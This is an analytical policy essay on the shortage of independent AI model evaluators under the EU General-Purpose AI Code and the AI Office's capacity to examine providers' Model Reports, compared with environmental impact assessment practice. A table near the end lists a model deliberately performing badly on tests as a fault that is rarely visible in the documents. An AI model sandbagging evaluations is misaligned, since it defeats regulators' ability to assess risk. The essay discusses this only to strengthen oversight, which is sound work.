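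Timing is the harder problem, because an evaluator has to hire a virologist and an engineer months before a provider needs them. It will lose money if the provider chooses someone else or relies on an exemption, and a small non-profit cannot take that risk often.

Evaluators also recruit from the same pool of engineers as AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who come from these companies may hold shares they cannot sell for some time, so an evaluator that hires them may gain skill but lose independence. However, people also choose where to work for reasons other than pay. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations.

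Testing a model for nuclear or biological weapons risks may involve classified information. Governments normally give security clearances to their own citizens, and a clearance from one country may not be valid in another. A European evaluator could therefore struggle to check whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. The Code does not require clearance, but the people best able to judge such an answer often work for governments and may not be free to work for a provider.

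Other people could do the work but are excluded because of where they live. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power, and notes that providers charge in dollars, which makes costs less predictable. In the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, people who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. Excluding local experts probably matters most in tests for harmful manipulation, where an evaluator may need to know a country's languages and politics.

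Finally, new AI evaluators have no settled method to learn. Anka Reuel told NPR that researchers haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A laboratory in an established science can train a graduate in a standard procedure, but an AI evaluator may have to invent part of the procedure for each new model.

### How EIA found its consultants

The EU made EIA compulsory in a 1985 directive but did not require competent experts until the 2014 reform, so consultancies had almost thirty years to hire staff and gain experience before the requirement. In 2013, Finland told the Council that formally competent people already wrote almost all of its reports.

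AI evaluators have had no such period, because the Code introduced the duty to use them and the qualifications they need at the same time, in July 2025, with enforcement a year later. EIA also had the advantage that universities had been training biologists, hydrologists and noise engineers for other purposes long before 1985. Consultancies had to teach these specialists to write a new kind of report, whereas AI evaluators are still developing their basic methods.

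Demand for EIA reports was also certain, because a developer cannot get consent without one, so a consultancy that hired an ecologist could count on some work for her. Demand for AI evaluators is less certain, because a provider that fails to appoint one can still release its model. The think tank interface argued for making outside assessment the default, which it expected to give new organisations enough certainty to enter the market.

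This comparison is based on the order of the rules, so it does not show how quickly the number of consultants grew or how good the early reports were. Poland's experience is a warning about quality, since anyone could write a report there for sixteen years, and Haładyj believes this did harm.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer a different precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system of independent inspection that now covers cars and medical devices. The association let boiler owners share inspectors whom few would have employed alone, and because it also insured the boilers, it presumably had a reason to inspect them properly. AI providers could likewise share the cost of standing evaluation teams for biology and manipulation, provided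 they did not control the teams.

### Ways to enlarge the field

Public money would help most where providers' demand for evaluations is irregular. The European Commission has invited bids to give the AI Office technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Contracts like this give evaluators income that does not come from providers. But they add little to the supply of evaluators if the winners move existing staff from providers' tests to the Commission's, so public bodies could reward bidders for training new people. Public bodies could also pay for a few standing teams where the shortage is worst and charge providers for each test.

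**Shared tools** save time on every evaluation. Christoph mentions AILuminate, a standard safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve hazard categories, and argues that a regulator in one country should be able to interpret results from an evaluator in another. Several authorities could then rely on one test. UK AISI's joint guidance covers how to choose benchmarks and make different evaluators' results comparable. If shared software cut a test from 6 team-weeks to 4.5, the 480 team-weeks would cover about 107 tests instead of 80. But evaluators still need specialists to judge the answers, and a provider can more easily train a model to pass a test that everyone uses.

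Accreditation could make newcomers easier to find and trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels of certificate and endorsements for specialities. A new team might start by evaluating minor updates and later move on to the most capable models. They also recommend legal protection for good-faith testing and partnerships between organisations that lack some of the necessary skills. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that one possible use of the Commission's network was a public shortlist of reviewers. With such a list, a provider could hardly claim to have searched properly if it had not contacted anyone on it.

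State laws in the United States take two approaches. In their 2025 versions, California's AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 provided for state-approved private organisations to certify AI models. Illinois's SB 315 concerns a duty on developers to undergo audits. A register helps providers find evaluators but does not train new ones. An audit duty gives firms a reason to hire, but at first it would increase demand for people who are already busy. American audits may also focus on a company's procedures, and a good record of doing such audits would not by itself qualify a firm to evaluate models under the Code.

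**Large audit and consulting firms** could add staff faster than any non-profit. Accenture has already entered the field through its work for Anthropic, and an employee of UL Solutions, a product-testing company, co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper. These firms have lawyers, secure offices and enough capital to pay people between contracts. But if they recruit their first fifty engineers from METR, Apollo and the AI companies, the number of skilled evaluators stays the same. They also sell other services. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. A large firm would increase the supply most if it trained its own security or life-science specialists in model evaluation and accepted no other work from the AI companies it evaluated.

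### Strict standards now, or looser ones while the field grows

Supporters of strict standards can point out that a weak test may be worse than none. If an inexperienced team misses a dangerous capability, the provider and the AI Office may both become less cautious, whereas a provider that reports it found no qualified evaluator has to allow for what it doesn't know. The exemption also lets that provider release its model under strict standards. And standards may be hard to raise later, once providers have signed long contracts with mediocre evaluators who would lose business if standards rose.

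The argument for looser standards is that evaluators learn by evaluating. If a provider may only appoint people with long experience, the same few groups will get all the work and nobody else will gain experience. A competent newcomer might also find something the provider's own staff missed. NPR notes that outside evaluators bring a different perspective and specialised knowledge. A newcomer with a background in election monitoring or chemistry could have both.

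How strict the standard for evaluators should be depends largely on how the AI Office treats providers that say they couldn't find a qualified one. If it accepts this easily, a strict standard could reduce the number of outside evaluations without improving those that remain, because providers would reject newcomers and then claim the exemption. If it requires exempt providers to make a substantial allowance for uncertainty, an exemption could mean a delay or a more restricted release. Providers would then have a reason to help new evaluators reach the standard.

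The AI Office could keep strict requirements for each test while making it easier for individuals to enter the field. It could require every team to have both subject knowledge and experience of evaluating models, as Appendix 3.5 already does, but let newcomers gain that experience as junior members of established teams. For manipulation and biological risk, where the shortage seems worst, it could accept partnerships between new specialist groups and experienced evaluators until a fixed date. The third draft of the Code similarly gave providers until November 2025 to find assessors. A new deadline would work better with public funding for training, since providers would otherwise spend the extra time competing for the same few teams.

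## The expertise of the authority that examines the report

Someone who is good at testing AI models can work for a provider or for the regulator that checks the provider's tests, but can hardly do both for the same model. The shortage of evaluators is therefore also a problem for the AI Office. EIA authorities have a milder form of this problem, because a council that examines a motorway report may need the same kind of ecologist as the company that submitted it.

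### What counts as sufficient expertise

Because Article 5(3)(b) of the EIA Directive requires access to expertise "as necessary", the authority's duty varies with the report. A county may be able to examine a report on a quarry with its own staff but need an outside tunnel engineer for one on a motorway. The authority needs enough expertise to examine the report, which is less than it would need to write it. An examiner does not have to model traffic noise along 40 kilometres of road, but should notice if the company's model relies on outdated traffic counts.

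The Directive sets no minimum number of specialists and no qualifications for them. It also does not require the authority to publish the names of the people who examined the report. Anyone who doubts an authority's expertise therefore has to judge it mainly by the authority's actions, such as whether it asked for a missing survey.

An authority's own specialists know the area and are available at short notice, but few councils receive enough reports to justify employing a bat specialist. A council can hire a consultant for a chapter its staff cannot judge. It still needs someone who knows enough to ask the consultant the right questions and understand the answers.

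Other public bodies, such as a nature agency or a water authority, also supply expertise. Under Article 6, Member States must designate the bodies with relevant responsibilities and give them an opportunity to comment. The Directive does not oblige these bodies to reply, and each may look only at its own subject. If the water authority says nothing about the motorway, the council cannot infer that the chapter on run-off is sound.

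### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands has had a standing expert body since the 1980s, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment. It is the independent committee that the Dutch government preferred to accreditation in 2013. A review normally goes as follows:

1. The competent authority sends the commission the EIA report and asks for advice. Under the planning law in force since 2024, it must do this for plans and may do it for individual projects.
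2. The commission forms a working group with a chair, a secretary from its own staff, and outside experts in the subjects that matter most. It leaves out people who have been involved in the project.
3. The group reads the report and usually visits the site.
4. It checks whether the report contains the information the authority needs for its decision, and whether that information is correct.
5. If something essential is missing, the developer can supplement the report, and the group can review the supplement.
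6. The commission publishes its advice.

The commission does not advise on whether the motorway should go ahead, and its advice does not bind the authority. But if the authority ignored a published finding that the bat surveys were inadequate, its decision would be hard to defend. Small municipalities gain the most, since they can consult specialists they could not afford to employ and the developer did not choose.

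### Article 9a and authorities that build roads

Under Article 9a, Member States must ensure that competent authorities work objectively and are free of conflicts of interest. The Directive allows an authority to approve its own project, for example when a regional government wants to build a road, but the Member State must then at least ensure "an appropriate separation between conflicting functions" within the administration. In this example, the officials who examine the report must be separate from those who want to build the road.

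The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in 2011, in the *Seaport* case from Northern Ireland. One government department both drew up development plans and was the official body consulted on their environmental effects. The Court did not require a second department, but it required the unit that gave the opinion to have real autonomy, including its own staff and resources. The case concerned the directive on plans and programmes, so it is only a guide to Article 9a. Still, the separation would hardly be appropriate if the head of road-building could reassign the official who examines the report.

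Article 9a does not mention the consultants authorities hire. But a council that asked the motorway company's regular ecologist to examine the wildlife chapter would hardly be working objectively. In a region with only three bat specialists, the council should ask all of them about their recent contracts with the company before hiring one.

### What courts expect of the authority

Article 11 lets members of the public with a sufficient interest, or whose rights are affected, challenge the decision before a court or similar body. In *Commission v Ireland* (2011), the Court of Justice held that an authority must itself assess a project's effects as well as identify and describe them. The ruling came before the 2014 reform, but an authority needs staff or advisers who understand the effects to make that assessment.

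In *Holohan* (2018), the Irish planning board had approved a road scheme in Kilkenny although its own inspector considered the information inadequate. The Court held that an authority that rejects an expert opinion calling for more information must give explicit and detailed reasons that remove all reasonable scientific doubt about the effects on the protected site. This test comes from the Habitats Directive, which protects certain natural sites, and does not apply to every EIA.

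The Polish ruling of 2013 was more lenient, since it let an authority rely on an opinion that it considered reliable and complete. That only makes sense if the authority can tell a reliable opinion from an unreliable one, and Article 5(3)(b) has since required this ability. None of these rulings sets how much expertise is enough. An objector would probably do better to point to a specific error that the authority missed than to complain that it employs no hydrologist.

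Little systematic evidence shows how well authorities meet the duty. Every six years, Member States must give the Commission any data they have on how many EIAs they carried out, how long these took on average and roughly what they cost, but they do not have to report how many specialists their authorities employ. In the Polish audit, only one in ten local bodies kept proper records of their assessments. This suggests weak administration, but the audit did not measure anyone's ability to examine a report.

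### Who works at the AI Office

More figures are available for the AI Office, though they differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the official numbers to a member of the European Parliament before enforcement began. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

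Journalists reported slightly fewer people in the summer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the evaluation unit, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) said the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but this may refer to the existing unit because the number is so close to the others.

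Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people in total, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

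These totals do not show how many people could examine a test for a particular risk. "Most" of 40 could be as few as 21, and a background in cybersecurity covers only one of the four compulsory risks. None of the published figures shows how many staff are virologists, chemists or specialists in manipulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September *New York Times* article that found the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

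The safety unit also had trouble filling its senior posts. tportal reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but had not worked directly on AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser, who supports model testing, was also vacant for a long time, but Mätzler reports that the Office has now filled it.

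The Office does not develop or sell models, so it is not directly comparable to a region that approves its own road, but it does both promote and regulate AI. The European Commission lists "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" among the Office's units, alongside those for safety and compliance. Combining these roles is common in public administration and does not prove bias, but Article 9a would be a reasonable model for separating them.

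### The scientific panel

The AI Office can also consult a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission set the rules for the panel in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission selects members through a public call, for renewable two-year terms. Members need up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, and they serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot send a colleague in their place.

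The panel may have no more than 60 members, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the Commission appointed 60. Their fields include the most advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing and effects on society. At least four fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country in this group. A fourth evaluator from Germany, however well qualified, would have to go on the reserve list.

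Panel members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The panel's secretariat publishes these declarations and the members' CVs, so outsiders can look for conflicts. The rule on contracts may not cover a member who works for an evaluation organisation that has a contract with a provider, because the member is not a party to that contract. The declaration should reveal the connection, but the Commission would have to decide whether it matters.

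For a particular task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If they need documents from a provider, at least a third of the panel (20 members if the panel has 60) must authorise the rapporteur to ask the AI Office for them. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, so the whole panel would not normally read a Model Report.

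The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a model, if a majority of its members agree. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel is still new, and its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, was its first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

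### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if a provider's answers to a request for information are insufficient, as Mondaq explains, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92(6), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, required the Commission to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations.

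The European Commission published draft rules in March 2026 and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline. It may ask for the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical or other limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the test.

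An expert whom the Commission appoints must:

- be independent of AI providers throughout the appointment;
- declare their interests, in the same way as members of the scientific panel;
- keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security protocols.

The Commission judges an expert's independence by considering shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It also considers earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The regulation does not list technical qualifications, because the Commission can set its selection criteria in each call for experts.

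The Commission can find experts by publishing a call and keeping a standing list of those who qualify, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by using a public procurement procedure. It also uses procurement to buy technical assistance, for example with evaluating AI agents. Developing tests under such a contract would not make a company an independent expert. Before the company could evaluate a particular provider's model under Article 92, the Commission would have to check the company's ties to providers.

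### Criticism of the rules on experts

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) considered the draft's independence criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. Uuk wanted the Commission to consider research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards, as well as jobs and contracts.

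He also recognised that the field is small, and proposed letting people come straight from providers until 2 August 2028. After that, an expert would be ineligible if a relationship with any provider had caused a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment before working for a provider.

The final regulation contains some of what Uuk asked for. The Commission added declarations of interest, which the draft lacked. It may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, although Uuk wanted it to be obliged to do so. The regulation sets no waiting period after an evaluation, so an expert could evaluate a provider's model in March and join that provider in April. The Commission also does not have to publish its results, and without them outsiders would find it hard to judge its experts' work.

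Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This protects providers from an expert who works for a competitor. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, so a provider cannot delay it just by objecting.

If the Commission intends to impose a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside technical experts can inspect documents in the Commission's file. The AI Office therefore needs staff who can defend a test in detail against well-paid specialists, even if someone else carried out the test.

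### Examining a Model Report

The AI Office would normally examine the Model Report before it considers a test of its own. A signatory must supply the reasons for choosing the evaluator, the details of access, any outside reports, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, with more samples if the AI Office asks.

Suppose a provider chooses the 12-person biosecurity laboratory from the earlier examples to test a new model. The laboratory asks the model 200 difficult biology questions, and the model answers 60 correctly. The provider reports a score of 30 percent, below its limit of 50 percent, and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

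An examiner could begin with the provider's reasons for choosing the laboratory. If the provider mentions eight doctorates in virology and microbiology but no experience evaluating models, it has shown only half of the qualification in Appendix 3.5. The examiner should ask who set up the software and wrote the prompts.

The description of access might then show that the laboratory had eight business days instead of the 20 in the Code's example, and tested only the version of the model with all its safeguards. The provider would have to justify both limits.

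Next, the examiner compares the laboratory's own report with the provider's summary. The laboratory might have written that the model refused to answer 70 of the 200 questions. Without safeguards, the model's score could then be anywhere from 30 percent, if it knew none of those 70 answers, to 65 percent, if it knew them all. Because 65 percent is above the provider's limit, the examiner can see without a new test that the provider's conclusion does not follow from the result.

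If the laboratory had not mentioned the refusals, the five samples would probably have revealed them. With 70 refusals among 200 answers, the chance that a random five include at least one is almost 90 percent. Rarer faults are much easier to miss. If a share *p* of the answers in a large test is faulty, the chance that five random samples include at least one faulty answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5.

| Share of answers with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
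|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |

Five samples are enough to notice that the software cut off half the answers, but not to check the grading. An examiner who suspects grading errors should ask for at least 30 samples and have a biologist regrade them without seeing the original marks.

These figures assume that the samples are random. A provider could pick five tidy answers, and the examiner could not tell from reading them that they had been picked. The AI Office could ask for a numbered list of all the answers and choose the sample itself.

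### Faults that only a new test can reveal

An examiner can learn from the documents what the evaluators did, but not what better evaluators would have found. The table shows how this limit applies to the most likely faults.

| Fault | Could an examiner find it in the documents? | Is a fresh test necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator lacked a necessary skill | Yes, from the reasons for the choice and follow-up questions | If the gap could have changed the result |
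| The evaluator had too little time or the wrong version | Yes, from the description of access | Yes, to obtain the missing result |
| The provider left out an unwelcome finding | Yes, if the evaluator's report is included | No |
| The evaluator graded many answers wrongly | Probably, with enough samples | No, if regrading the saved answers is enough |
| The evaluator used weak prompts or tools | A skilled reader might suspect it | Yes |
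| The model deliberately performed badly | Rarely | Yes, preferably with access to its internals |
| The provider released a different version from the one tested | Only if the version records disagree | Yes, if the difference could affect the risk |

Weak prompting is probably the hardest of these faults to judge from the report, because a badly prompted model gives much the same results as one that lacks the knowledge. The examiner could compare the external evaluator's result with the provider's own and investigate any large gap, in either direction. This comparison would miss a mistake that both teams made.

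A fresh test would not settle every question either, because a second laboratory's score would not reveal whether the provider had pressed the first to soften its wording. Correspondence and interviews would be more useful for finding this out. AP reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff during investigations and has set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

Before ordering a full evaluation, the AI Office could ask the provider in the example to let the laboratory repeat only the 70 refused questions on a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If the model answered 10 of them correctly, its score would rise to 35 percent and the provider's conclusion could stand. If it answered 50 correctly, the score would rise to 55 percent and the Commission would have good grounds to intervene.

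### Checking evaluators without hiring them

The earlier middle estimate was that providers need 120 outside tests a year. If an examiner spent five working days on the documents for each test, the work would take 600 days a year, or three full-time people at 200 working days each. Repeating a test with a team of four over six weeks would take 120 working days, as much as examining the documents for 24 tests. If the AI Office repeated one test in ten, that would take another 1,440 days a year, or about seven more people.

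On these assumptions, about ten people, a quarter of the safety unit, could do both. The unit also has other work, such as incidents, guidance and requests for information, and releases tend to come at the same time. But having enough staff seems to be less of an obstacle than having the right specialists for each risk.

The AI Office can examine the documents largely without depending on the evaluators. A university virologist who has never tested a model can judge whether the laboratory instructions it gives would work, and an engineer on the Office's staff can look for faults in the software. The scientific panel can help with questions of method. For cyber offence, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

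But fresh tests require people skilled at eliciting a model's abilities. Some of the safety unit's early recruits came from that small field. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names one from Google and another from UK AISI. Hiring such people gives the Office testers who no longer work for a provider or an outside evaluator, but leaves fewer testers for everyone else.

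Outside experts would be harder to find. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI, and METR and Accenture work with Anthropic. The Commission would have to consider those relationships before appointing any of them, even to test a third company's model. It would lose most of the best-known evaluators if it disqualified everyone with a recent contract, but ignoring the contracts would mean that providers' regular evaluators were checking one another.

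The list of relationships that the Commission must consider covers an expert's ties to providers, but not to the evaluator whose work the expert would be checking. The two might be former colleagues or compete for the same contracts, which could make the expert too lenient or too harsh. The general declaration of interests might reveal such a tie, but the Commission should ask about it directly.

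The Dutch commission can usually avoid this problem because the Netherlands has many ecologists, and one who works in Groningen can review the report on a road in Limburg. The earlier estimate assumed only four teams for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If one of them had tested the model and two others worked for the same provider, the Commission would have one team left, which might be busy.

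The AI Office could reduce its dependence on these teams by combining its own testing engineers with subject specialists from universities, public laboratories and, where governments agree, other countries' AI institutes. The engineers would be scarcer than the specialists, so the Office would gain most from employing enough engineers to run at least one test at a time. Its standing list of experts could then consist mainly of virologists, chemists and election specialists who have never worked for an AI company.
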